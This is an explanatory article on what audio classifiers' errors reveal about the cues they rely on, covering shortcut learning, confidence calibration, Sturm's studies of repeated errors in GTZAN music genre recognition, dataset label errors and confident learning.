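# What the errors of audio classifiers reveal about the cues they rely on

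## Cues, confidence and why errors carry information

An audio classifier is a program that assigns a label to a sound recording, such as the species of a bird or the genre of a song. Developers judge classifiers mainly by accuracy, the share of test recordings that receive the right label. Accuracy doesn't show which properties of the sound a classifier relies on. A classifier of bird recordings can reach the same accuracy whether it responds to the song or to wind in the background. The recordings it gets wrong are often a better guide, because they include the cases where song and wind point to different labels.

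### From waveform to label

A digital recording is a list of numbers, each a measurement of the microphone signal at one instant. In *The "Horse" Inside*, Sturm (2016) took apart a music classifier to find out what it had learned. The classifier's input was ten seconds of single-channel sound at 22,050 measurements per second, or 220,500 numbers.

For most classifiers, software first converts that list into a spectrogram, a picture with time along one side, frequency along the other and energy as brightness. To make it, the software cuts the signal into short frames and measures the energy at each frequency in each frame. The most common kind is the mel-spectrogram, whose frequency bands are narrow at the bottom and wide at the top, roughly as in human hearing. Ye, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Deep Audio Classifiers*, turned each five-second clip of environmental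 sound into a grid of 128 bands by 250 time steps. A neural network then processes the grid much as it would a photograph. Its layers reduce the grid to a list of numbers called features. The last layer combines these into one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. A detector with only two classes may use a cut-off instead. For example, the cough detector that Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026) examined in *SECURE-AI* reports a cough when the probability of one passes 0.7.

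Each of these steps can contribute to an error. Details that the spectrogram discards cannot influence the label, but silence or noise that the software adds to pad a short clip can affect it.

### Cues, shortcuts and a horse

A cue is any property of a recording that changes the classifier's output, whether or not it is relevant to the task. A good bird detector uses birdsong as a cue. Wind is a spurious cue if it often occurs with the label "bird" in a particular dataset but has no bearing on what "bird" means. A partial cue belongs to the class but is not enough to identify it. Tempo is a partial cue for dance styles, because waltzes have a typical tempo but other dances share it.

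A confound is a factor that varies with the label in a dataset, so their effects can't be separated using that dataset alone. Wind, for example, can be a confound in a collection of recordings used to detect birds, even before a classifier is trained on it. A classifier that relies on the wind has learned a shortcut, a decision rule that works only while wind and birds occur together. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) describes a well-known case from image recognition, in which a network labeled green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, and applies the same idea to speech.

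Researchers use most of these terms loosely, which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) criticizes. The paper also rejects the idea that a correlation has to be weak to be spurious. Even if wind accompanied every bird in a dataset, the correlation would be spurious because wind is not part of the sound a bird makes.

Sturm calls a system a "horse" if it appears to solve a problem but does not. The name comes from Hans, a horse in Germany who, in the early 1900s, appeared to answer anyone's arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst worked out that Hans was responding to the questioners' movements. People bowed slightly as they asked a question, which started him tapping, and unknowingly straightened up when he reached the right number, which stopped him. Hans failed when he was blindfolded or when nobody present knew the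 answer.

Asking Hans more ordinary sums would not have exposed him, because a horse that calculates and a horse that watches the questioner give the same answers. Pfungst had to arrange conditions in which their answers would differ. Sturm points out in *How music listening programs can be easily fooled* that a system that is a "horse" may still be quite sufficient for a particular application.

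### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose a test set has 1,000 clips, 500 with a bird and 500 without. There is wind in 450 of the bird clips and in 50 of the others. A "wind model" labels a clip "bird" whenever it contains wind, and ignores everything else. It gets 450 clips of each kind right, so it scores 90%. A "bird model" responds to birdsong and errs at random on one clip in ten, so it also scores 90%. On average, the two models even have the same confusion matrix, a table that counts how often each true class received each predicted label, with 50 missed birds and 50 false alarms. However, the wind model's errors all fall on bird clips without wind and windy clips without birds, while the bird model's errors are spread at random across the test set.

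| Clips | Number | Errors of the wind model | Expected errors of the bird model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, wind | 450 | 0 | 45 |
| Bird, no wind | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| No bird, wind | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| No bird, no wind | 450 | 0 | 45 |

On the 100 clips where wind and label disagree, the wind model scores 0% and the bird model about 90%.

The table also shows how much one recording can reveal about which model is at work. All of the wind model's errors come from the disagreeing clips, but only one in ten of the bird model's errors do. If an investigator who doesn't know which model is at work draws one error at random and it comes from a disagreeing clip, the odds in favour of the wind model increase tenfold. If the investigator instead draws a correct answer at random and it comes from an agreeing clip, the odds increase by a factor of only 1.1 (900 out of 900 against 810 out of 900).

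Strictly speaking, the information comes from the disagreeing clips, not just from the errors on them, since a correct answer on one would rule out the wind model. If every clip were labelled for wind, one could sort the clips by class and wind and compare accuracy across the four groups, without looking at individual errors. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) defines its "group labels" this way, as the pair of a class and the presence or absence of a confounder. But few datasets record wind, because whoever compiled them had no reason to think of it. Errors are useful because they lead to the disagreeing clips before anyone has named the confound, though only if such clips exist. If all 500 bird clips had contained wind and none of the others had, the wind model would have made no errors to study.

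Real classifiers usually fall somewhere between the two models. For example, Akbasli and Serin (2026), in *Patient-level validation of a foundation-model pipeline for pediatric lung sounds*, tested a classifier on 19,693 lung sounds from 736 children. Physicians had marked each sound as normal or as abnormal (crackles, wheezes and the like). The classifier scored a randomly chosen abnormal sound above a randomly chosen normal one about 95% of the time. The researchers suspected that it was using the length of the marked sound as a shortcut, since 71% of the abnormal sounds were in the shortest third, and length alone achieved 78% on the same measure. The classifier did much better than that, so it must also respond to something other than length.

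The errors nevertheless followed the suspected pattern. The classifier caught 89% of the abnormal sounds among the shortest third of all the sounds, but 53% among the longest third. It also wrongly flagged 13% of the normal sounds in the shortest third, compared with 2% in the longest. Part of this difference comes from using one cut-off for all lengths. When Akbasli and Serin adjusted the cut-off within each third, the detection rate for long abnormal sounds rose to 68%, which closed only some of the gap. It is also unclear what kind of cue length would be. If crackles are naturally brief, length is a partial cue. But the software padded every sound with faint noise to fill two seconds, so length was also indicated by the amount of padding, which has nothing to do with the lungs.

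### Confidence, margin and calibration

Besides a label, a classifier produces a number that people read as its confidence. The last layer gives each class k a score zₖ, which can be any number, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive values that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The sum runs over all the classes. If the scores for bird, engine and rain are 3, 1 and 0, softmax gives 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The confidence is the largest value, 0.844. Only the differences between scores matter, so 103, 101 and 100 would give the same result. Classifiers that can report several sounds at once, as with overlapping birdsong, apply the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), to each score separately, so their outputs need not add up to one.

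When a classifier makes an error, it also matters how far the true class's probability fell below the predicted class's. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *TCPα*, write p̂ for the probability of the predicted class and p* for that of the true class, and the margin is p̂ − p*. If the clip in the example was really an engine, the margin is 0.844 − 0.114 = 0.73. For a correct prediction it is zero. Computing the margin requires the true label, so it can be used to study past errors but not to warn of new ones. A system in use can only compute the gap between its two most probable classes.

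A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that out of all the predictions it makes at 0.8, about 80% are right. The standard measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

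ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and N is the total. For example, 100 predictions might fall into two bins. The lower bin has 40 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.60, of which 26 are right, so its accuracy is 0.65 and the gap is 0.05. The upper bin has 60 with a mean confidence of 0.95, of which 48 are right, so its accuracy is 0.80 and the gap is 0.15. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.11. The lower bin is underconfident and the upper bin is overconfident, but the ECE does not distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence.

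A low ECE does not imply high accuracy, as *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) notes, nor does it imply that a model relies on the right cue. Suppose the wind model gives "bird" a probability of 0.9 whenever there is wind and "no bird" a probability of 0.9 whenever there is no wind. It is right on 90% of the 1,000 clips, always with a confidence of 0.9, so its ECE is zero. On the 100 clips where wind and bird presence disagree, its confidence is still 0.9, but it is always wrong. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) makes the general point that calibration guarantees apply to populations of predictions and cannot identify which individual predictions to trust.

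### High confidence on unfamiliar sounds

Softmax assigns probabilities that sum to one across the classes in the training data, with no option for "none of these". A bird classifier that receives a door slam must therefore divide the full probability among its bird classes. This would be harmless if the split were even, but it often isn't.

One reason a classifier can be confident about an unfamiliar sound is extrapolation. Its last layer multiplies features by weights and adds the results, so the scores keep growing as the features do. If an odd recording doubles every feature, scores of 3, 1 and 0 become roughly 6, 2 and 0, and confidence rises from 0.84 to 0.98, although the sound may resemble nothing in the training data. Another reason is overlap between the features of new and familiar sounds. Training favours features that separate the training classes, and a new kind of sound may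 produce much the same features as a familiar one. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026), a paper on text, summarises 2021 work by Pearce and colleagues that found overlap to be more important than extrapolation.

It is easy to get audio classifiers to give confident answers about unfamiliar sounds. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, trained a network to tell seven machines apart by their sound with 97.6% accuracy, then gave it recordings of eight machines that were not in its training data. A confidence cut-off that accepted 95% of the familiar clips also accepted 36% of the unfamiliar ones. Sturm reports a music classifier that confidently assigned genres to random compositions.

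In the cough detector, unfamiliar sounds made up over 40% of everything it reported as a cough, more than real coughs did. Solkhan and colleagues measured how far each recording's features lay from those of the typical correctly detected cough, using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the features normally spread. The average distance was 63.4 for false alarms and 44.7 for true detections, and a randomly chosen false alarm was farther away than a randomly chosen true detection 86% of the time. Overlap therefore cannot be the whole explanation here, because much of the difference was still present in the features but was lost in the final scores. The distance was harder to use as a filter, because the best cut-off on one half of the data rejected most of the true coughs in the other half.

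### How well calibrated audio classifiers are

Neural networks are widely considered overconfident. Early evidence from audio supported this, but more recent results are mixed. In one early study, Ye and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ESC-50, a collection of 2,000 environmental sounds, and found that the network's mean confidence was 0.91 while its accuracy was 0.84.

*Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (Schwinger, McEwen and colleagues, 2025) compares four classifiers on eight sets of field recordings. Perch v2 and a ConvNeXt model were underconfident on all eight, while AudioProtoPNet and BirdMAE were mostly overconfident. AudioProtoPNet ranked species best overall but was not among the two best calibrated. The choice of recordings mattered at least as much as the choice of model. Perch v2's expected calibration error (ECE) ranged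 from 0.014 on one set to 0.225 on another. Its ECE on the pooled recordings was 0.009, lower than on any single set, so the pooled figure is nearly useless to anyone working in one particular forest.

Other studies also found both underconfidence and overconfidence. *Audio Question Answering with GRPO-Based Fine-Tuning and Calibrated Segment-Level Predictions* (2025) found the sound tagger BEATs underconfident. In *Uncertainty-Aware Crossmodal Fusion for Classification of Animal Behavior* (2026), one method was underconfident on a dataset of dog barks and overconfident on another animal dataset. Akbasli and Serin's lung-sound classifier overstated the probability that a sound was abnormal.

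An acceptable average calibration error can also hide two faults that cancel out. *Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Acoustic Pedestrian Detection* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.075 for a system that detects pedestrians by sound. The system was right only about 18% of the time when it reported a pedestrian and was much too confident in those predictions, but it was not confident enough when it reported none. Sorting predictions by confidence alone put both kinds in the same bins, where the opposite errors offset each other and lowered the ECE.

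Poor calibration is often easy to correct. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, T, before the softmax. With T = 2, the scores 3, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.63 instead of 0.84, and the order of the classes stays the same. *Emotion as a Distribution* (2026) used temperature scaling with T at about 2.7 to reduce the ECE of an emotion recogniser from 0.20 to 0.02 without changing any predicted labels. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* (2026) used a more flexible correction, which reduced the ECE of one model from 0.11 to 0.06 and of the other from 0.16 to 0.07.

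This rescaling helps people who want to act on the probabilities, but it does very little for those looking for cues, because it changes no labels and so leaves every error in place. The cough detector needed an extreme correction, with a T of 8.57 and a new cut-off. Mean confidence then exceeded accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, down from 16.5. The F1 score, which combines the share of reported coughs that are real with the share of real coughs that are reported, rose only from 62.8% to 64.7%.

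Whether errors get lower confidence scores than correct predictions matters more for error analysis. Errors do tend to score lower, but with many exceptions. Singh and colleagues studied a classifier of ragas, the melodic frameworks of Indian classical music. A randomly chosen correct prediction had higher confidence than a randomly chosen error 84% of the time, and 81% of the time on a second archive with different recording conditions.

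Solkhan and colleagues measured uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and treats disagreement between runs and indecisive outputs as signs of uncertainty. Strangely, wrong predictions were less uncertain than right ones, and keeping only the more certain half lowered accuracy from 78% to 60%. After temperature scaling, though, the more confident half beat the original accuracy by over 11 percentage points, so the reversal may be due more to Monte Carlo dropout than to the detector.

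Audio-language models answer written questions about a recording in words, so they don't assign probabilities to a fixed list of classes. Researchers estimate their confidence in other ways, for example by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the answers agree in meaning. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (Kuan, Huang and Lee, 2026) found that such measures identified wrong answers better than raw word probabilities on general tests, but not reliably on questions about absent sounds or questions with no answer. These estimates depend on the sound to some degree. *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs* (Grace and Wang, 2026) found that removing the audio weakened error detection about ten times as much as removing the question.

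### What a confident error adds

A classifier might label two engine recordings "bird", one with probabilities of 0.46 for bird and 0.44 for engine, the other with 0.97 and 0.01. Under softmax, the difference between two classes' scores equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the bird score is higher by 0.04 in the first recording and by 4.6 in the second. Almost anything could produce a difference of 0.04, including a little background noise, and a retrained network might well give the opposite answer. A borderline error like this mainly shows that the classifier barely separates the two classes for that recording.

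A lead of 4.6 is harder to attribute to chance. If real birds typically produce a lead of that size, then something about this engine affected the classifier as strongly as a bird would, and an investigator can look for it.

An error's score has to be compared with the scores the classifier gives to real birds, because an error at 0.95 is not unusual in a classifier that gives 0.95 to nearly everything. A confident error is therefore a wrong prediction that scores as high as the classifier's correct ones. The threshold has to come from the same classifier on the same kind of data, because calibration varies too much between models and datasets for a fixed number to work.

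Even so, a high score does not identify the cue. A lead of 4.6 can come from one strong cue or from several weak ones together. Properties of sound also often occur together. Wind brings low-frequency rumble with it, so all 100 errors of the wind model would fit "rumble" as well as they fit "wind". A recording can also score highly without containing anything that usually marks the class, as the unfamiliar machines showed.

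One of the researchers listened to 186 of the cough detector's false alarms and sorted them by content. About 61% were speech, mostly people saying letters or counting. This suggests that the detector relies on short bursts across many frequencies, because a cough appears that way in a spectrogram and a clipped spoken letter looks rather similar. Another 9% contained no sound, and the detector was confident about those too. Silence has no bursts, so something else caused these errors. The sorting relies on one listener's judgement and covers only a sample of the errors.

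The listener heard no cough in 12.5% of a sample of 176 "missed coughs", which suggests that the reference labels for those recordings were wrong and the classifier was probably right. The burst explanation for the spoken letters is still a guess. To test it, someone would need to soften the onset of each letter, leave the rest of the recording unchanged and check whether the cough score falls.

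## Repeated and confident errors in music genre recognition

A classifier trained once can mislabel a recording just because of the particular examples it learned from. One can test for this by retraining it many times and checking whether the error recurs. *Two Systems for Automatic Music Genre Recognition* (Sturm, 2012) did this with two programs that assign genres to music. *Classification Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Sturm, 2013) added a third program, compared the scores behind wrong and right answers, and asked people to listen to the misclassified recordings.

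Both studies used GTZAN, a collection of 1,000 thirty-second excerpts of recorded music, with 100 in each of ten genres: blues, classical, country, disco, hip hop, jazz, metal, pop, reggae and rock. George Tzanetakis compiled it for a 2002 paper, in which the best system reached 61% accuracy. Ten years later, several systems were above 80%, and Sturm quotes researchers who wondered whether machines were already better at learning genres than some people.

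### The three systems

The first system, AdaBFFs, cuts an excerpt into overlapping 46-millisecond frames and takes 60 measurements of each, mostly of the overall shape of the spectrum. It records the average and spread of each measurement over stretches of about three seconds. Thousands of very simple decision trees then vote for or against each genre, with weights set in training, and the genre with the highest total becomes the label.

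SRCAM describes each excerpt with 768 numbers that measure how quickly the energy in each frequency band rises and falls. To classify a new excerpt, it finds a small set of training excerpts whose weighted sum comes close to the new excerpt's numbers. It then compares each genre's part of that sum with the new excerpt and picks the genre whose part is closest. An earlier version had a reported accuracy above 90%, but Sturm traced that figure to a flaw in the experiment.

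MAPsCAT, which Sturm added in 2013, uses scattering coefficients, which describe patterns in the sound at short and long time scales and hardly change if the sound shifts slightly in time. It treats each genre as a cloud of points around the average of its training excerpts, and picks the genre under which a new excerpt is most probable.

None of the three directly measures anything a music critic would mention, such as which instruments are playing or what the lyrics are about. They might still detect such things indirectly, so Sturm had to examine their behavior.

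### Errors that survive retraining

Sturm tested the systems with ten-fold cross-validation. He divided the excerpts at random into ten equal parts, trained each system on nine, tested it on the tenth, and rotated until every part had been tested once. He repeated this procedure ten times with new random divisions. Each system therefore gave every excerpt ten labels, each from a version that had not trained on that excerpt.

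He then sorted the excerpts by their ten labels. An excerpt is *consistently correct* if all ten labels match its GTZAN label. It is *consistently misclassified* if all ten are the same wrong label, and *persistently misclassified* if all ten are wrong but not all the same. The rest are right in some runs and wrong in others.

| | AdaBFFs | SRCAM | MAPsCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 80.0% | 83.5% | 83.0% |
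| Consistently correct | 709 | 743 | 782 |
| Consistently misclassified | 85 | 73 | 110 |
| Persistently misclassified | 35 | 32 | 19 |
| Right in some runs, wrong in others | 171 | 152 | 89 |

Two of these numbers are sums over the ten genres and differ from the totals printed in Sturm's preprint. For SRCAM, the preprint gives 73 persistently misclassified excerpts, but the genre counts add up to 32. For MAPsCAT, it gives 855 consistently correct excerpts, but the genre counts add up to 782. The 855 must be a mistake, since a system that always got 855 excerpts right would have an accuracy of at least 85.5%.

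These errors are not random. AdaBFFs got 120 of the 1,000 excerpts wrong in all ten runs. If it had an independent 20% chance of getting an excerpt wrong in each run, the chance of ten errors in a row on that excerpt would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. An average run of AdaBFFs produced 200 errors, so the 85 consistent ones were a little over 40% of the total. For MAPsCAT the share was about 65%.

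The ten runs aren't independent experiments, though, because any two training sets for the same excerpt share about 90% of their music. A confound found throughout GTZAN is therefore present in every training set. An error that occurs consistently across the runs doesn't depend on a few particular training excerpts, but it might not appear if someone trained the system on a different collection.

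The counts also depend on how a system learns. MAPsCAT has the highest number of both consistent errors and consistent successes, but this may only be because its averages barely move when a tenth of the data changes. It doesn't necessarily rely on worse cues than the other two systems.

### How confident the systems were

The three systems don't produce probabilities that one can compare directly, so Sturm used a different score for each. For AdaBFFs it is the sum of the weighted votes for a genre over the whole excerpt. For MAPsCAT it is the logarithm of the probability of the excerpt under a genre's cloud, added up over the 40 sets of measurements that the excerpt yields. For SRCAM, which looks for the smallest gap, he had to turn errors into a score:

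C(k) = (J_max − Jₖ) / Σₗ (J_max − Jₗ)

Here Jₖ is the gap that remains when the system uses only the training excerpts of genre k, and J_max is the largest gap for any genre. Suppose three genres have gaps of 2, 5 and 6. The differences from the largest gap are 4, 1 and 0, so the scores are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.

For Disco, Sturm compared these scores between the consistent errors and the Disco excerpts that the system always labeled correctly. The consistent errors included Disco excerpts that always got another label and excerpts of other genres that always got the label "Disco". The two groups were mostly indistinguishable. For SRCAM, all the consistent errors scored within one standard deviation of the mean for the correctly labeled excerpts. All of them scored within two standard deviations for AdaBFFs, and all but one did for MAPsCAT.

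Sturm's conclusion that the systems were as confident in these errors as in their correct answers is slightly too strong. Two standard deviations is a wide band. If the scores of the correct answers followed a bell curve, about 95% of them would fall within two standard deviations of their mean. With AdaBFFs and SRCAM, most of the errors also scored below the average correct answer, so confidence did carry some information. But no score threshold could have separated the errors from the correct answers, and many of the errors were confident by any reasonable standard.

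He also measured the margin by which the winning genre's score exceeded the score for Disco. For each system, he took a consistent error with a small margin as a borderline case and tested which other errors had clearly larger margins over the ten runs. Of the 30 Disco errors he tested, 16 had clearly larger margins. These tests assume that the ten runs are independent, which they aren't, so the number is only a rough guide.

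Letting a classifier decline to answer can reduce its errors without removing them all. *Music genre recognition with risk and rejection* (Sturm, 2013) tested a classifier on finding the classical music among 951 GTZAN excerpts after training on another collection. When it had to answer every time, one version missed 3 classical excerpts and wrongly labelled 47 others as classical. With the option to decline and a higher penalty for errors involving classical music, it missed none and wrongly labelled 19 as classical, but left 78 excerpts for a person to label.

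There is other evidence that a high score doesn't require anything a person would recognise as the genre. In the 2012 study, Sturm changed the systems' answers by lightly filtering the sound, and he also used the systems to select music that they scored as highly typical of a genre. He randomly combined 1,198 short loops from GarageBand, a music program, four at a time, and kept only the combinations that a system scored very highly for some genre. For AdaBFFs this meant a probability above 0.999. About one random combination in five passed.

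Twenty people who had first correctly identified the genres of ten real excerpts listened to one such combination per genre from each system. On average, they named the system's genre for 1.85 of the 20 combinations, while guessing would have given 2. The combination SRCAM selected as reggae contained a loud banjo, and 90% of the listeners called it country. The candidates were random mixtures, so there may have been little convincing reggae to choose from. But the systems could have rejected them all, and they gave very high scores to music that sounded to people like a jumble of genres.

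### From "Funkytown" to "Mamma Mia"

Once the misclassified pieces are identified, one can listen to them. Sturm did this for Disco, and he points out that researchers in the field rarely said which pieces of music a system had got wrong.

AdaBFFs and SRCAM labelled "Funkytown" by Lipps, Inc. as Reggae in all ten runs. More than half of the reggae excerpts in GTZAN are by Bob Marley, Dennis Brown, Burning Spear and Gregory Isaacs, and "Funkytown" sounds like none of them. MAPsCAT always labelled ABBA's "Mamma Mia" as Metal, a category made up largely of bands such as Metallica, Iron Maiden and Black Sabbath. AdaBFFs and SRCAM always labelled "Knockin' on Heaven's Door" by Guns N' Roses as Disco.

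A system that recognised genre by instruments, rhythm or singing would be unlikely to make these errors even once, let alone repeatedly. The errors are therefore good evidence that the systems don't use the cues people use, but they reveal much less about which cues the systems rely on. "Funkytown" might share a spectral balance, a rate of fluctuation or some feature of its production with reggae records, and we can't tell by listening which of these caused the error.

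All three systems consistently misclassified the disco song "I Love the Night Life" by Alicia Bridges, but AdaBFFs labelled it Blues, SRCAM labelled it Hip hop and MAPsCAT labelled it Rock. If the song simply sounded like another genre, the systems would probably agree on which one. It seems more likely that each system relies on a different cue in the song, or that the song is far from what all three learned about disco and each assigns it to a different nearby genre.

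Sturm called other errors "forgivable", including all three consistent Disco errors that the two systems shared in the 2012 study. One was a 1991 song by La Toya Jackson, released more than ten years after disco's peak in the United States. Listeners on the music site last.fm tag it mainly as pop. Another was Evelyn Thomas's "Heartless", from 1984, which has no "disco" tag.

The third was the opening of "No More Tears" by Barbra Streisand and Donna Summer. The song is a good example of disco, but the label doesn't fit the 30 seconds in GTZAN, which are slow singing over piano and strings before the drums and bass come in. An error here is equally consistent with a system that relies on a disco beat and one that relies on something irrelevant, so it can't help to decide between them.

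All three systems always labelled Afrika Bambaataa's "Looking for the Perfect Beat", an early hip hop record from 1982, as Disco. A generous reader could excuse this error because early hip hop artists rapped over disco records, but Sturm notes that this assumes the systems learned that history from the 90 hip hop excerpts they trained on.

### Asking listeners

Sturm ran a listening experiment to avoid relying on his own ear. He first played volunteers one typical excerpt from each of the ten genres, and only the 24 people who identified all ten went on. They then heard 12-second excerpts of music that the systems had consistently misclassified. Each excerpt came with two genre labels, the one in GTZAN, which a person had chosen, and the one the system had given. The listener had to say which one the person had chosen.

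If the systems made the same kinds of errors as people, listeners should find it hard to reject the wrong labels, but for most excerpts they found it easy. All 24 listeners rejected Metal for "Mamma Mia". Two systems had labelled "Funkytown" as Reggae, so each listener judged it twice, and Reggae got one of the 48 votes.

Sturm counted an error as appropriate if listeners preferred the system's label, or if their votes were close enough to an even split that chance could explain the difference. This rule is lenient, since with 24 listeners even a 16 to 8 vote for the human label counted as undecided.

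| Consistent errors judged appropriate | AdaBFFs | SRCAM | MAPsCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disco excerpts given another label | 4 of 9 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 11 |
| Other excerpts labelled Disco | 1 of 10 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 12 |
| Total | 5 of 19 | 4 of 15 | 4 of 23 |

The preprint's summary gives 6 and 14 instead of the 5 and 12 in the second row. The summary seems to include excerpts that the systems labelled Disco but the listeners never heard, while the table here counts only excerpts they heard. By either count, people could easily tell more than three quarters of the wrong labels from labels chosen by a human.

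Six of the 13 appropriate errors were disco excerpts that a system had labelled Pop. Many listeners said disco and pop were the hardest pair to tell apart, and many couldn't explain how they had decided, beyond the "feel" of the music or whether it sounded "old" or "more produced". If people can't name the cues behind their own choices, a researcher may not be able to identify a classifier's cues by listening to its errors.

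People who chose Disco for "Looking for the Perfect Beat" moved on after 4.9 seconds on average, while those who chose Hip hop listened for 9.5 seconds. The record may well sound like disco at first, and people who heard more of it changed their minds or never made the mistake. Brief listening can't explain the same mistake in a system that averages over the whole excerpt.

The test required listeners to choose between two labels even if neither seemed right, and some complained that "Mamma Mia" was really pop. Sturm also tested only errors that involved Disco, and only those that recurred in every run, which are likely to be the strangest. The results therefore can't be used to estimate what share of all errors would look odd to people. Even a system that made only human-like errors might not use human cues. For example, it could confuse disco with pop because both have the same loudness.

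### When the label is wrong

Listeners agreed with some of the errors. For example, GTZAN labels "Electric Boogie" by Marcia Griffiths as Reggae, but SRCAM always labelled it Disco, and listeners chose Disco far more often than expected by chance, so it is sensible to conclude that the Reggae label doesn't fit. The main alternative to explaining a repeated, confident error by the classifier's cues is that the classifier is right and the reference label is wrong. Retraining can't rule this out, because a good classifier would confidently disagree with a wrong label every time.

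Wrong labels are more common among consistent errors than elsewhere. Together, the three systems consistently misclassified 31 different Disco excerpts. Sturm excluded 8 of these from the listening test because he already considered their labels doubtful. He had found only 10 doubtful labels among all 100 Disco excerpts, so the systems consistently misclassified most of the excerpts with doubtful labels, compared with about a quarter of the others. Anyone who collects repeated errors to study cues will therefore also collect label errors.

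A prediction can be wrong even when the dataset's label is also wrong. One excerpt with a doubtful label is "Always and Forever" by Heatwave. The dataset labels it Disco, but last.fm listeners tag it as soul. AdaBFFs classified it as Country. Rejecting Disco was reasonable, but the prediction of Country still needs an explanation.

GTZAN had many such problems, and for a long time hardly anyone noticed. Sturm catalogued them in *The GTZAN dataset* (2013) and gave detailed counts in *The State of the Art Ten Years After* (2014). The collection originally came without the names of artists or songs. Of about 100 published works that used it, Sturm found only five besides his own that showed any sign that someone had listened to the music. One of the five reported that no artist seemed to appear twice, but the collection has at most 329 artists, and Bob Marley alone accounts for 35 of the 100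 reggae excerpts.

Sturm identified most of the songs with fingerprinting software, which matches a recording against a large database, and by hand. He then found the following:

- 50 exact repetitions, where two excerpts are essentially the same piece of audio
- 21 cases where two excerpts probably come from different parts of the same recording
- 13 cases of the same song in different versions
- 52 excerpts that may have the wrong label
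- a number of distorted excerpts, including one in which the last 25 seconds are useless

To find the doubtful labels, he compared the tags that last.fm listeners had given each song with the most common tags in each GTZAN genre. GTZAN labels "Johnnie Can't Dance" by Wayne Toups & Zydecajun as Country. The song's main tags are "zydeco", with a weight of 100, and "cajun", with 50. Both are common among the blues excerpts, so Blues gets 150 points, while Country gets 16, from the tag "country". A system that labels the song Blues is therefore not clearly wrong. By this measure, a classifier that made no musical mistakes could score as low as 94.8% on GTZAN.

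The tags are an imperfect guide because anyone can add them. The top tags for one song by the rap group Public Enemy included "glam rock" and "Symphonic Rock", and Sturm had to discount cases like this by hand.

Repetitions can also cause errors that have nothing to do with genre. The same excerpt of "Tie Your Mother Down" by Queen appears under both Rock and Metal. When one copy is in the test set, the other is usually in the training set with the other label. A system that matches recordings closely would then get both copies wrong nearly every time, and an investigator might waste a long time looking for the cue behind these errors.

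More often, though, repetitions hide errors. Sturm compared the usual random division of GTZAN with one in which no artist appeared in both the training and the test data. Without shared artists, MAPsCAT's accuracy fell by 25 percentage points and SRCAM's by 22, leaving both below 56%. A simple baseline lost only 7 points. Much of the apparent success of the two better systems must have come from recognising something that an artist's recordings have in common, such as a voice or a studio sound. This shortcut mostly produced correct answers in the original tests, so nobody could have found it by studying the errors.

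Sturm doesn't conclude that researchers should stop using GTZAN. His own analysis depended on it, and knowing its faults made some of the classifiers' errors easier to interpret. *Music Genre Classification Revisited* also warns of GTZAN's repetitions and mislabelling while noting how widely researchers have used it.

### Confident learning

Checking 1,000 excerpts by ear is feasible, but many datasets are far too large for that. Confident learning uses a classifier's predictions to find labels that are probably wrong. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes the method for any type of data and any classifier that gives probabilities.

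The first step is to get a prediction for every item from a version of the classifier that did not train on it, for example by cross-validation. The method then sets a threshold for each class. The threshold tⱼ for class j is the average probability that the classifier gives to class j over all the items that have the label j:

tⱼ = (1/nⱼ) Σ p̂ⱼ(x), summed over the nⱼ items x with the label j

An item with some other label i counts as a likely j if its probability for j is at least tⱼ. If it passes the threshold for several classes, it counts as the most probable of them. If it passes none, it is left out of the count. Using thresholds is fairer than taking the most probable class, because if a classifier tends to give high probabilities to pop, an item needs an unusually high one to count as mislabelled pop.

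Suppose there are six excerpts, three with the label Disco and three with the label Pop:

| Excerpt | Label | Probability of Disco | Probability of Pop | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Disco | 0.90 | 0.10 | Disco |
| B | Disco | 0.80 | 0.20 | Disco |
| C | Disco | 0.10 | 0.90 | Pop |
| D | Pop | 0.20 | 0.80 | Pop |
| E | Pop | 0.30 | 0.70 | Pop |
| F | Pop | 0.55 | 0.45 | neither |

The threshold for Disco is the average of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.10, which is 0.60. The threshold for Pop is the average of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.45, which is 0.65. Excerpt C is labelled Disco, but its probability of 0.90 for Pop is above the Pop threshold, so the method flags it as probably mislabelled. The classifier also gets excerpt F wrong, because F is labelled Pop and its most probable class is Disco, but the method doesn't flag it because its probability of 0.55 for Disco is below the Disco threshold.

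The counts go into a table of given labels against likely true ones. Here, two excerpts labeled Disco are probably disco, one labeled Disco is probably pop, and two labeled Pop are probably pop. The method then scales each row to match the total number of items with that label, so the two Pop excerpts count as three. It estimates that one label in six is wrong. A user can then remove the flagged items and retrain the classifier.

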